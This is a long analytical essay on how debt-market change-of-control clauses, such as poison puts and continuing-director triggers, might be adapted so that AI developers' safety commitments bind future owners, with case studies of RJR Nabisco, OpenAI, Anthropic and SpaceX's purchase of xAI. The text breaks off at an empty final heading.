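# Change-of-control clauses, poison puts and dead-hand proxy puts as precedents for AI safety commitments

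## How debt contracts respond when a company is sold

A change-of-control clause is a contract term that gives one party new rights when the other party gets a new owner or a new board. These clauses appear in leases, licences and executives' pay packages, but much of the debate about them has concerned debt. In a bond, the usual version is the poison put, which lets investors sell their bonds back to the company at a fixed price after a takeover. A related term, the proxy put, lets a lender demand repayment if most of the board's seats go to directors the old board did not approve. In a dead-hand proxy put, the company's board cannot switch off that right by approving the new directors, and only the lender can waive it.

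These clauses matter to AI because a developer's safety promises may not bind its next owner. A company might sincerely promise to test its models before release, or to hold back a dangerous one. A buyer with other priorities could drop that policy, much as the buyer of a cautious borrower can drop the caution that its lenders relied on. One remedy would be a contract in which a duty about the safe development or use of AI begins, or grows stricter, when the developer is sold. No court appears to have ruled on whether such a duty is enforceable, so any answer has to be inferred from how courts have treated similar clauses in debt contracts.

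### What lenders are promised, and how a buyout hurts them

A company can borrow a large sum by selling bonds, promising investors interest at a set rate and repayment of the principal on a set date. The terms are in an indenture, a contract that a trustee administers for all the bondholders. The other main way to borrow is a syndicated loan, in which a group of banks lends under one credit agreement and one bank acts as agent for the rest. Bondholders may be numerous and may never meet, so they find it much harder than a handful of banks to renegotiate when circumstances change. The original wording therefore matters more to them.

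Both kinds of contract contain covenants. *What are high-yield corporate bonds*, from the US securities regulator (the SEC), describes these as terms that protect bondholders by restricting actions that could affect the company's ability to pay. A covenant might cap further borrowing, limit dividends, or stop the company from pledging its factories to someone else. Lenders want these promises because they can lose everything they lent if the business collapses, but they earn only the agreed interest if it triples in value, and the shareholders keep the rest.

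A leveraged buyout strains that arrangement. As the Chicago Fed's *Buyouts and Bondholders* (1989) explains, a small group of investors, often including the company's managers, buys all the shares with borrowed money, using the company's assets as collateral. The company ends up owing the money borrowed to buy it.

Suppose a company worth $100 million owes bondholders $30 million. Its value could fall by 70% and the bondholders would still get their money back. A buyer then has the company borrow another $60 million and uses the cash to pay the departing shareholders. If the value of the business later drops to $60 million, it won't cover the $90 million of debt. Lenders recover about 67 cents on the dollar if they all rank equally, but the old bondholders may get nothing if the new lenders hold collateral and rank first. The old bonds lose value as soon as investors hear of the deal, even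 if the company hasn't missed a payment, because they still pay an interest rate that suited a much safer borrower.

### RJR Nabisco

RJR Nabisco, which sold Oreo cookies and Winston cigarettes, had "A"-rated bonds before October 1988. On October 20 its chief executive, F. Ross Johnson, proposed a $17 billion buyout, at $75 a share. A bidding war followed. On December 1 a special committee of the board recommended a $24 billion offer from the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR), at roughly $109 a share.

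Michel and Shaked's *RJR Nabisco* puts the company's long-term debt at about $5.3 billion before the deal and its total debt at about $26 billion after it. The company had owed 82 cents for every dollar of shareholders' equity, and Michel and Shaked expected that to rise to about $20. Its interest bill for all of 1988 was $579 million. Two years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *RJR Retires $2.4 Billion in Junk Bonds*, it paid $845 million in a single quarter, which was less than it had been paying.

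Three estimates of what bondholders lost roughly agree. *Event Risk Covenant Rating Announcements and Stock Returns* (Norton and Pettengill, 1998) gives a price fall of 17%. *Coupon Resets Versus Poison Puts* (Fields, Kidwell and Klein, 1994) reports a loss of $800 million, and *Poison Bonds* (Wang and Xia, 2023) cites an estimate of $1 billion. Those losses are 15% and 19% of the $5.3 billion of long-term debt. Shareholders' roughly 224 million shares, meanwhile, were worth close to $12 billion more at KKR's price than at the $56 they traded at before Johnson's offer.

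RJR was an extreme case, and economists disagreed at first about whether bondholders usually lost money in buyouts. The Chicago Fed looked at 20 buyouts from mid-1984 to mid-1988 and found that bond prices changed by about half a percent on average, which it could not distinguish from zero. But the eight bonds that lost value fell by 7.5% on average. Warga and Welch (1993), in *Bondholder Losses in Leveraged Buyouts*, then used a major investment bank's own price quotes and found significant losses in the buyouts of 1985 to 1989. The choice of data seems to explain much of the disagreement. Billett, Jiang and Lie (2010), in *The effect of change-in-control covenants on takeovers*, point out that the exchange prices in one earlier study came mostly from small trades by individuals, while the more liquid market was between large dealers.

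Warga and Welch put bondholders' losses in leveraged buyouts at less than 7% of shareholders' gains, so taking value from lenders was a side effect of most buyouts rather than the main source of profit. Asquith and Wizman's *Event risk, covenants, and bondholder returns in leveraged buyouts* (1990) found that bonds with no covenant protection lost value in buyouts, while strongly protected ones gained.

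### Why the court would not add a missing term

Metropolitan Life (MetLife) and a smaller insurer, Jefferson-Pilot, which together held about $350 million of RJR's bonds, sued the company. They could not point to a broken covenant. The indentures let RJR merge with any US corporation that took on its debts, and buyers could read in the prospectus that nothing limited its unsecured borrowing. The insurers relied instead on the duty of good faith and fair dealing that New York law reads into contracts. They argued that RJR had used its strong balance sheet to attract investors, so everyone understood that it would not wreck its own credit.

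In *Metropolitan Life Ins. Co. v. RJR Nabisco, Inc.* (1989), the United States District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected that argument. Judge Walker held that an implied duty can only protect benefits that the parties bargained for. Here those were regular interest payments and the eventual return of principal, and RJR was still paying. He contrasted an earlier case against Boeing, in which the contract promised bondholders notice before the company redeemed their bonds and the court required that notice to be adequate. MetLife instead wanted the court to add a promise that the contract did not contain, and Judge Walker declined to "shoehorn into an indenture additional terms plaintiffs now wish had been included."

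MetLife's internal memoranda weakened its case. In 1982, after the buyout of Reeves Brothers cut the value of bonds MetLife held, one memorandum proposed closing the "loophole" with a covenant on changes of ownership. It called such covenants fairly standard in loans to privately held companies, but predicted that large public companies would resist them because having to repay old debt would raise the cost of an acquisition. A 1985 memorandum warned that insisting on takeover protection in public bonds would in effect shut MetLife out of that market. Judge Walker saw that this contradicted MetLife's case, because if every borrower already took the protection for granted, asking for it in writing would not have driven MetLife away.

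The insurers also offered no workable limit on their theory. Judge Walker noted that it might have let bondholders stop RJR from entering a new line of business or from buying Del Monte, the canned-fruit company it acquired in 1979. He also held that RJR did not owe bondholders the loyalty that a trustee owes a beneficiary. He followed *Simons v. Cogan*, a 1988 Delaware decision that treats a bondholder as a creditor whose protection comes from the contract.

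The ruling came from a trial court applying New York law to sophisticated investors, and the judge left open whether similar indentures might support further implied benefits for different parties. The insurers could also replead their fraud claims. Someone who relied on an AI developer's public statements about safety could try to distinguish the case on those grounds. Still, under the court's reasoning, anyone who leaves out a term has little reason to expect a court to supply it later.

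The history of two of MetLife's loans may be more useful to a drafter than the holding. In 1975 MetLife lent Del Monte $50 million under an agreement that restricted the kind of borrowing RJR later did. R.J. Reynolds, RJR's predecessor, took on the debt and its restrictions when it bought Del Monte four years later. In December 1983 Reynolds asked MetLife to delete the restrictions, and MetLife agreed in exchange for a guarantee from the parent company and the weaker covenants in its public bonds.

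Much the same happened with a $100 million loan that MetLife had made to Reynolds itself in 1976. Reynolds's 1985 purchase of Nabisco Brands would have broken the debt limit, so MetLife accepted the public covenants in return for new lending on terms it liked and the right to turn its notes into bonds it could sell to the public. The opinion recounts this history as background, and nobody litigated whether the Del Monte restrictions had survived the sale of the company. But MetLife had once had the written protection it was asking the court to imply, and had traded it for other terms.

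### The first poison puts

Judge Walker remarked that investors could negotiate change-of-control covenants in future bonds. Many were already doing so. One such covenant, the poison put, typically lets the holder sell the bond back to the issuer at face value or about 1% more. After a buyout like RJR's, an investor with this protection whose bond was trading at 83 cents on the dollar could collect at least 100 cents, and the buyer would have to provide the cash.

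Wang and Xia, drawing on earlier work by Kenneth Lehn and Annette Poulsen, report that 2.6% of 198 new corporate bonds included a poison put in 1986, and 32.1% of 327 did in 1989. Among riskier bonds (those below investment grade), the 1989 share was over 71%. Crabbe (1991) found in *Event Risk* that over 40% of recent investment-grade industrial bonds had covenants against this kind of loss, though this is a narrower group that excludes banks and utilities. Early poison puts were mostly a feature of risky debt, but they have since spread to most new investment-grade issues.

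Two data points three years apart are not enough to tell how much of the rise RJR caused, but investors did change their behaviour around the time of the deal. Fields and colleagues report that MetLife said it would stop buying debt without protection against such events, a stand it had thought too costly in 1985. They also found that average weekly sales of new investment-grade corporate bonds fell from $555 million to $255 million in the five months after the takeover, so companies that wanted to borrow now had a reason to offer that protection.

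A poison put did not guarantee bondholders much protection. Some early versions applied only if the existing directors opposed the takeover, and Fields and colleagues note that boards generally agree in the end, even when a bid starts out hostile. RJR's board committee recommended KKR's offer, so such a put would not have protected MetLife. The stronger "super poison puts" introduced after the RJR buyout usually required both a listed event, such as a merger or a large payout to shareholders, and a downgrade of the bonds below investment grade.

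The wording varied so much that in July 1989 the rating agency Standard & Poor's began grading the covenants themselves on a five-point scale. By the end of 1990 it had graded 145 bond issues, according to Norton and Pettengill. Nine received the top grade, for strong protection, and 65, nearly half, received one of the bottom two, for weak protection or next to none.

### Boards, votes and contracts that outlast them

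A company can come under new control without being bought. Shareholders elect the directors, usually at an annual meeting, and most vote by proxy, meaning that they authorise someone else to cast their votes. Normally the board's candidates run unopposed. In a proxy contest, a dissatisfied shareholder puts up rival candidates and campaigns for votes. If the rivals win most of the seats, they control the company. A lender may see much the same danger in this as in a buyout, since the new majority could borrow heavily or sell off assets. Some debt contracts therefore treat such a win as a change of control too.

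A company still owes its debts after all its directors and shareholders have changed, because the company itself is the party to the contract and is legally a separate person from them. The form of a sale can matter more. Someone who buys the shares gets the company with its obligations, and in a merger the surviving company ordinarily inherits them. Someone who buys only the assets may be able to avoid taking on a contract unless its terms prevent that. RJR's indentures, for example, allowed the company to sell substantially all its assets only to a buyer that assumed the debt.

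The power to bind future boards comes with duties. Delaware, where RJR and many other large US companies incorporated, puts the board in charge of the business. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of care, which broadly means making informed decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. Under the business judgment rule, courts usually defer to directors who meet both duties. Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) lists two more demanding standards: enhanced scrutiny, under which directors who fend off a takeover must show that they responded reasonably to a real threat, and entire fairness, which applies to some deals where directors have a conflict of interest.

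A change-of-control clause can conflict with these duties even when it is perfectly worded. Directors who agree to make their own removal expensive may be protecting the company's access to credit or their own jobs. A lender suing to enforce the clause would argue mainly about its text, as MetLife had to, while a shareholder suing the directors who signed it would question why they agreed.

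## What AI developers have promised if they are sold

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given people outside their management a say in who controls the company. A sale of OpenAI needs the approval of its nonprofit parent, which must notify California's attorney general before giving it. At Anthropic, an independent trust elects most of the directors, and a merger would ordinarily need the board's approval. These arrangements could stop a bad sale, but they do much less to bind the buyer after a sale.

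### OpenAI's bargain with two states

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as AI that can work on its own and do most paid work better than people can. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its for-profit business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, OpenAI instead put the business into a new public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by the nonprofit. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns.

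California and Delaware had leverage because they supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general got covenants in return for not objecting to the recapitalization, as a lender does in return for its money. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) is dated October 27, 2025, and Delaware announced its own terms the next day.

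Some of these commitments are strong. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. But a sale could undo the structure that both commitments depend on.

### Twenty-one days' warning

The California memorandum requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general "at least 21 days' prior written notice" before it consents to a change of control of the PBC. The nonprofit must give the same notice before it consents to a change in the PBC's mission, the loss of its own sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

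The notice must include all the material facts, and an incomplete one doesn't count as filed. The attorney general can also hire experts to review the deal and charge the nonprofit for the reasonable cost. Their help matters because three weeks is a short time to assess a very large merger. RJR's board took 42 days to go from its chief executive's first proposal to recommending a bid. But a merger of that size usually takes months to close after signing, so an attorney general who objected would still have some time to act.

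The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto. One paragraph mentions the cost of "making the determination", but the document does not define that determination or specify what would follow from a negative one. An attorney general who opposed a sale would presumably have to sue under the state's existing powers over charitable assets. If the nonprofit never gave notice, the attorney general could sue over that breach in San Francisco's Superior Court, which the memorandum names for disputes. Because the attorney general and the nonprofit are the only parties to the memorandum, an employee or customer who feared a sale would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act.

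The wording is also open to argument, because the memorandum doesn't define "change of control" and the duty arises only when the nonprofit is about to consent to one. If a single buyer bought out all of the PBC's other investors while the nonprofit kept the special shares that let it choose the board, the nonprofit might have nothing to consent to, and so no notice to give. That could be sensible, since the nonprofit would still control the board, but the buyer would be the company's main source of capital and could put heavy pressure on it.

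A more serious omission is that the California terms have no equivalent of a proxy put to cover a change in the nonprofit's own board. OpenAI has already been through such a change. Its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. If that happened again, the change of directors alone would not require notice to California. Delaware's terms might cover it, because they promise that state's attorney general advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". The announcement doesn't specify how many days' notice is required or define a significant change.

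### The nonprofit's consent

OpenAI's strongest protection against a sale is the nonprofit's right to refuse one. Under the memorandum, the PBC needs the nonprofit's prior written approval to sign or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets. "Deemed Liquidation Event" is a venture capital term that usually covers a merger that leaves the existing shareholders without a majority, or a sale of substantially all the assets. The memorandum leaves the details to other documents. The PBC also needs approval to amend its mission and to create new shares that vote on directors, except for one existing class of shares.

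In a sale, the PBC would therefore negotiate terms and ask the nonprofit to approve them. If the nonprofit was inclined to agree, it would have to send the attorney general a complete notice and wait at least 21 days before it could approve the deal and let the PBC sign. Asset sales are also covered, which is useful because such a sale can easily exclude the seller's contracts.

The value of the consent right depends on who sits on the nonprofit's board. The memorandum requires only two of the nonprofit's directors, one of them the chair of the safety committee, to stay off the PBC's board. The others can serve on both, so largely the same people could be asking for approval and granting it. A lender would put little value on a covenant that the borrower's own directors could waive. That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its nonprofit directors owe their duties to the nonprofit,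 its mission and the public, and those who serve on both boards must take annual training on how these duties differ from their duties to the PBC. An attorney general could sue if they approved a sale that betrayed the mission, but the initial decision would still be made by directors who may serve on both boards.

The right also lapses if the nonprofit stops holding its special Class N shares, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to give them up. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue otherwise because "change of control" is undefined.

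The nonprofit's control of the PBC's board has a smaller gap. The memorandum gives the nonprofit the "sole power" to appoint the PBC's directors, but omits "sole" from the power to remove them. Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove directors too, though the nonprofit would choose the replacements.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic has relied on special classes of shares instead of an agreement with a state. It is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust its main innovation. The trust holds a class of stock that originally let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise,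 and says the arrangements insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out who would vote on what.

| Shares | Main holders | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class T | The trust | Elect and remove a majority of the board |
| Class F | The seven co-founders, through one company | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
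| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| Class A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
| Class N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it; the shares generally become Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

Someone who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would have only 49.9% of the votes on general matters and could not vote on the trust's directors. Buying Class N shares and converting them wouldn't help, because the founders' block stays at 50.1% of the total however many other shares exist. The price would put off most buyers anyway. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, about 60 times what KKR offered for RJR Nabisco. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that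 an agreement with Anthropic also caps the stake of Amazon, a large investor, at 12%.

Delaware law ordinarily requires both the board and the holders of a majority of the voting stock to approve a merger. If Anthropic's founders wanted a merger, they could supply the shareholder vote by themselves. They also elect three directors and the trust elects four, so on a full board they would need to persuade only one of the trust's directors.

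The trust has less control over one of those four seats than over the others. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays TechCrunch's coverage, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and put the matter to a vote of employees. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee. If the director favoured a sale and the employees agreed, the trust might be unable to remove the director in time to stop it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes more generally that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

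Anthropic, like the holders of some early poison puts, has much better protection against a hostile buyer than against a friendly one. Employees might well resist a sale that threatened the company's mission. But they also hold shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 an employee revolt helped restore the chief executive the board had removed.

Control of Anthropic will shift as its founders leave. KSL reports that once most of them have gone and their special stock has ended, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a challenger usually has to win two annual elections to gain a majority. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage, but describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees might approve a well-priced sale to a well-run buyer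 without asking for much on safety.

The trust also had a right to notice, at least before the public offering. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the certificate of incorporation then in force and found that Anthropic had to tell the trust before a majority of its shares changed hands and before it transferred a sufficiently capable AI model. The duty to give notice of a model transfer is unusual and valuable because it could apply to a deal in which nobody bought the company. The trust had no direct veto over either event, so it would have had to act through the directors it elected.

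Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could also terminate the trust. But loops found no such power in the certificate, which allowed the trust's shares to become ordinary stock only if both the trust and a supermajority of several share classes consented. The two accounts are compatible if the power is in the separate trust agreement, where loops supposed it must be. If the power survived the public offering, the people who could remove the protection include those who would profit most from a sale.

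### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's best-known conditional promise depends on a competitor's progress rather than a sale. Its 2018 Charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." The Charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

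Like a change-of-control clause, this promise creates a duty when an outside event occurs. But the Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is value-aligned or how likely it is to succeed. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements", and courts are often reluctant to enforce a promise whose main terms the parties haven't settled. The rival would have the most obvious reason to sue, but it would have signed nothing and given nothing in return.

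The attorneys general might have a better claim. According to Delaware's announcement, OpenAI committed that the PBC would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. California's memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter, but only describes it as containing the principles the PBC will use. An attorney general in either state could argue that OpenAI had to keep the promise to assist a rival, but Delaware's wording supports that argument better.

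OpenAI has already moved away from the promise without being sold. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles, published in April, left it out, and took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The promise was still on the Charter page in June. The California memorandum requires notice of a change to the mission in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, but not of a change to the OpenAI Charter, a separate document. A clause that protected safety commitments only after a sale would not cover this sort of retreat, and would protect little if the developer had weakened the commitments before the sale.

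### What a buyer would have to keep

If OpenAI's nonprofit approved a sale and the attorney general let it proceed, the California memorandum would remain in force, since both parties must agree in writing to end it. But it has no clause on successors, and the buyer would not be a party to it. Many of its terms also describe powers that the nonprofit would have given up in the sale.

The contract that the memorandum requires the PBC to sign with the nonprofit might last longer. It gives the safety committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. If a buyer acquired the PBC's shares, the PBC would still be bound by the contract, just as RJR still owed its bondholders after the buyout. The contract could therefore work as a safety obligation that survives a change of owner, though nobody seems to have designed it for that purpose. The weak point is again the nonprofit,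 which could agree to cancel the contract as part of the sale. It would have to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum gives the attorney general no right to refuse the change.

According to KSL, Anthropic's filing considers what would happen if the trust's shares passed to someone who was not bound by the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This continues their general duty to balance that purpose against other interests, but it does not require any particular test or a pause in development. Delaware law leaves enforcement mainly to stockholders, and after a complete takeover the buyer would be the only one.

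The holders of these rights may also trade them away. One expert told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms. California would also have an economic interest in that negotiation. Its memorandum opens with the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to the state. OpenAI must give the same 21 days' notice of a plan to move its headquarters elsewhere as it must give of a change of control. A future attorney general might accept weaker safety terms to keep the company in California, much as MetLife traded away its Del Monte restrictions.

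## Choosing the events that trigger the obligation

California's memorandum with OpenAI uses the phrase "change of control" without defining it. Debt contracts rarely leave the term undefined. They usually list several events, any one of which triggers the lenders' rights, because control can pass in several ways and each definition covers only some of them. Drafters of an AI clause can start from the same list, though some of its definitions fit AI developers badly.

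### Buying more than half the votes

The most familiar trigger applies when a person or group acquires more than 50% of a company's voting shares. It covers both a buyout like RJR's and a hostile bidder who buys shares from the public without the board's help. Contracts often count the shares that a buyer "beneficially owns", a term from US securities law that broadly means shares the buyer has the power to vote or sell, whoever's name is on the register. The law also treats investors who act together as one group. Without these rules, a buyer could avoid the trigger by spreading a controlling stake across several friendly funds.

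A drafter who borrows the term "beneficial ownership" also takes on its complications. Mondaq's *Indentures Meet the Securities Laws* describes a 2015 case about $600 million of notes issued by subsidiaries of Foresight Energy, a coal company. The parties disputed who beneficially owned what. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, ruled for the noteholders' trustee, finding that the issuers had broken the contract by not offering to buy the notes back.

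A trigger based on the share of votes someone holds works poorly at a company like Anthropic, where whoever held the Long-Term Benefit Trust's shares could choose most of the directors without holding any of the general votes. A better trigger for such a company is someone acquiring, by any means, the power to elect or remove most of the board. At OpenAI, that wording would cover the nonprofit's loss of its right to appoint directors, even if no shares changed hands.

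### Mergers, and a majority of 50.06%

Few lenders want every merger to count as a change of control, since the borrower may only be absorbing a small rival. A common test is whether the borrower's old shareholders end up with most of the votes in the merged company.

Strine (2007), in *Law Debenture Trust Company of New York v. Petrohawk Energy Corp*, considered a merger that narrowly passed this test. KCS Energy had issued $275 million of notes in 2004. Holders could sell the notes back if a merger left KCS's former shareholders without a majority. In April 2006, KCS agreed to merge into Petrohawk, another energy company, for a mix of cash and Petrohawk shares. Based on the share counts at signing, KCS's shareholders would have held 49.88% of the votes after the merger, and KCS's chief executive told investors that the deal would be a change of control.

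Petrohawk then redeemed 590,271 of its preferred shares before the merger closed. This reduced the total number of votes and left KCS's shareholders with 50.06%, about 92,500 votes more than half. The noteholders' trustee argued that Petrohawk had broken the rules for redeeming those shares. Strine replied that the shares no longer existed either way, and that a company does not breach its debt contracts by structuring a deal to avoid a trigger. He cited the RJR ruling in support.

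KCS's executives had employment contracts that set the threshold at 51%, so the same merger was a change of control for them, and they collected about $15 million.

A higher threshold, such as 60%, would make this kind of engineering more expensive but wouldn't prevent it. A drafter could also require the parties to calculate the percentage as if neither company had redeemed or issued shares in the year before closing. More broadly, the clause could cover any deal structured mainly to avoid it. That could lead to a dispute about motive, but motive would be easier to prove if a chief executive had told investors that the trigger would apply.

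The KCS noteholders also argued that Petrohawk's directors could not count as directors of "the Company", because the indenture defined that term as KCS and didn't mention successors. Strine rejected this, partly because the noteholders were suing Petrohawk as the company that owed them money. He added that contractual duties normally survive a merger unless the contract clearly provides otherwise. That should reassure anyone relying on a developer's safety contract, but defining the developer to include its successors would avoid the argument.

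### Selling the company in pieces

Debt contracts usually restrict a sale of "all or substantially all" of the borrower's assets. Winter (1982) interpreted that phrase for the federal appeals court in New York in *Sharon Steel Corporation v. the Chase Manhattan Bank*. The borrower, UV Industries, had an electrical equipment business, some oil and gas properties, and a metals business. In one guarantee, it had promised that it "will not dissolve or otherwise dispose of all or substantially all of its assets" unless the buyer took on its obligations. Its indentures had similar terms.

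UV's shareholders approved a plan to liquidate the company in March 1979. It sold the electrical business for $345 million and most of the oil and gas properties for $135 million. In November it sold everything it had left to Sharon Steel for $518 million. Sharon claimed that it had bought "all" of UV's assets and could therefore take over the debt on UV's old bonds, which carried attractively low interest rates.

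Winter pointed out that under this literal reading, UV would still own "all" its assets after selling everything, because the cash from Sharon would count as an asset just as the cash from the earlier sales did. The court instead looked at the assets UV held when it adopted the plan. Sharon had bought 51% of them by book value, and the operating businesses it bought had produced only 13% of UV's operating profit. That wasn't enough, so UV had to pay off the bonds. Winter set no minimum percentage because he didn't think the question was close.

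The lenders in that case wanted the court to find that Sharon had not bought substantially all the assets. Someone enforcing an AI safety clause would usually want the opposite finding. Winter's approach would still help, because it treats a planned series of sales as one event. But he distinguished such a series from sales that a company makes in the regular course of business, with no plan to liquidate. A developer that sold its data centres one year and its models the next might have no such plan on paper. To cover this, a clause could add up all sales over, say, 24 months, whether or not they belonged to a plan.

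Measuring assets by book value is a bigger problem. Accounting rules generally treat research spending as an expense, so a model that was very costly to develop may barely appear on the balance sheet, while the chips that trained it appear at close to what the company paid. A developer could sell its best model and still keep nearly all its assets by that measure. Winter cited an earlier case, *Campbell v. Vose*, in which the court found that a company had sold substantially all its assets when it sold its only operating asset, even though it kept two-thirds of their book value. That precedent would help, but naming the assets that matter would be safer. The main one is a model's weights, the numbers set during training that anyone needs to run it.

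Parties to a new AI clause would also lack an advantage that these bondholders had. Winter treated the phrase as standard wording with one meaning across the market, which a judge could settle as a matter of law. He reasoned that investors couldn't compare bonds if juries read the same words differently. "Transfer of a frontier model" has no settled market meaning, so a court would probably pay more attention to what the particular parties intended. Worked examples in the contract would give the court evidence of that intent.

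### Replacing most of the directors

KCS's notes had a second trigger, which covered proxy contests. It applied once "a majority of the Board of Directors of the Company are not Continuing Directors." A continuing director was someone who had been on the board when KCS issued the notes, or whose nomination or election a majority of the continuing directors had approved.

A continuing-director clause offers little protection against a friendly sale. After Petrohawk merged with KCS, the combined board had five Petrohawk directors and four from KCS, so at least one of the Petrohawk five had to count as continuing to avoid triggering the clause. Five days before closing, KCS's board approved all nine. The noteholders objected that nobody had formally elected the Petrohawk five to the merged board. Strine held that KCS's approval was enough, because the clause was meant as limited protection against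 hostile acquisitions and left the existing board to decide whether a transaction would trigger it. Shareholders of Amylin and SandRidge later went to court over how boards should use that power.

An AI developer's directors may be the people selling it, in which case the trigger would depend on the sellers' consent. The trigger might also not have applied to the upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023, because the directors who left did so as part of a deal over who would replace them and could easily have approved their successors in the same document. A safety clause could instead count every change of director within 12 months, approved or not, or let someone outside the company decide whether to approve new directors. The 12-month limit is needed because ordinary retirements will eventually replace most of any board.

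### Requiring a second event

A double trigger, like the one in "super poison puts", requires both a sale and a downgrade. Borrowers accept it more easily because they don't have to repay their lenders when a stronger company buys them. It also works fairly well for debt, because rating agencies already grade the bonds and can easily spot a large new loan.

The equivalent for AI would be a sale followed by some sign that safety had got worse, such as the buyer withdrawing the developer's published safety policy, cutting its safety staff by half, or failing an outside evaluation. This trigger would place no extra burden on a careful buyer. But safety has no widely accepted counterpart to an investment-grade rating, and the buyer would control much of the evidence. The decline might also take a year or more to show, by which time the buyer could have released several new models.

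A drafter could have the sale start the obligation at once and a good report from an evaluator named in the contract end it. The buyer would then have a reason to cooperate quickly, whereas under an ordinary double trigger it would benefit from delay.

### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

The largest test so far of change-of-control terms at an AI developer came on February 2, 2026, when Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and owns the social network X. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion. According to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*, xAI had inherited $12 billion of debt when it bought X in 2025, and xAI and X, once combined, had borrowed at least $5 billion more. Yet the sale to SpaceX did not oblige xAI to repay its bondholders.

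People familiar with the deal told Reuters that its structure, which used two intermediary companies in Nevada, had avoided the debt covenants. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* infers the likely steps from Nevada filings:

1. SpaceX set up a temporary subsidiary, which merged into xAI's holding company. The holding company survived, and its shareholders received SpaceX shares.
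2. The holding company, now owned by SpaceX, then merged into a new limited liability company that SpaceX also owned.

The borrowers were further down the corporate structure. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its public offering, identifies them as subsidiaries such as X Corp. and X.AI LLC. If TaxProf Blog is right about the steps of the deal, those subsidiaries did not merge with any other company.

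This structure would avoid a clause that covered only mergers by the borrower itself. It is less convincing as a complete explanation, because SpaceX still ended up owning all of xAI, which a clause that counted indirect ownership would normally cover. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, gave Reuters another reason to expect no repayment. Debt contracts commonly exempt purchases by "permitted holders", which Woodruff said covered "the principal investor and its affiliates". The principal investor was Musk, and SpaceX would "presumably" count as his affiliate.

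The ownership figures support Woodruff. TaxProf Blog notes that Musk reportedly held more than half of both companies, and *SpaceX's IPO filing* (Morningstar) later put his share of SpaceX's votes at 85.1%. SpaceX's accountants also treated the two companies as under common control, though the debt contracts may have used a different test from the accounting one.

Musk was an outsider to Twitter's noteholders when he bought the company, now called X, in 2022. Twitter had $1.7 billion of notes outstanding and, according to SpaceX's filing, bought back about $1.67 billion of them that November "in settlement of the change in control". By 2026, Musk's other companies could buy xAI freely because he was its founder.

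The 2026 deal did trigger terms in two other contracts. xAI had issued a customer warrants, which are rights to buy its shares cheaply, and when the merger closed, they all automatically converted into SpaceX stock. The purchase also put SpaceX's $1.5 billion credit facility into "technical default", even though SpaceX had borrowed nothing under it, because xAI's subsidiaries brought too much debt. The banks waived the default a month later. Their debt limit applied regardless of who had controlled xAI before the deal, so a permitted-holder exemption didn't prevent the default. An AI clause could similarly be triggered directly by a dangerous condition, such as the closure of the safety team, whoever owns the company.

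### What became of the debt

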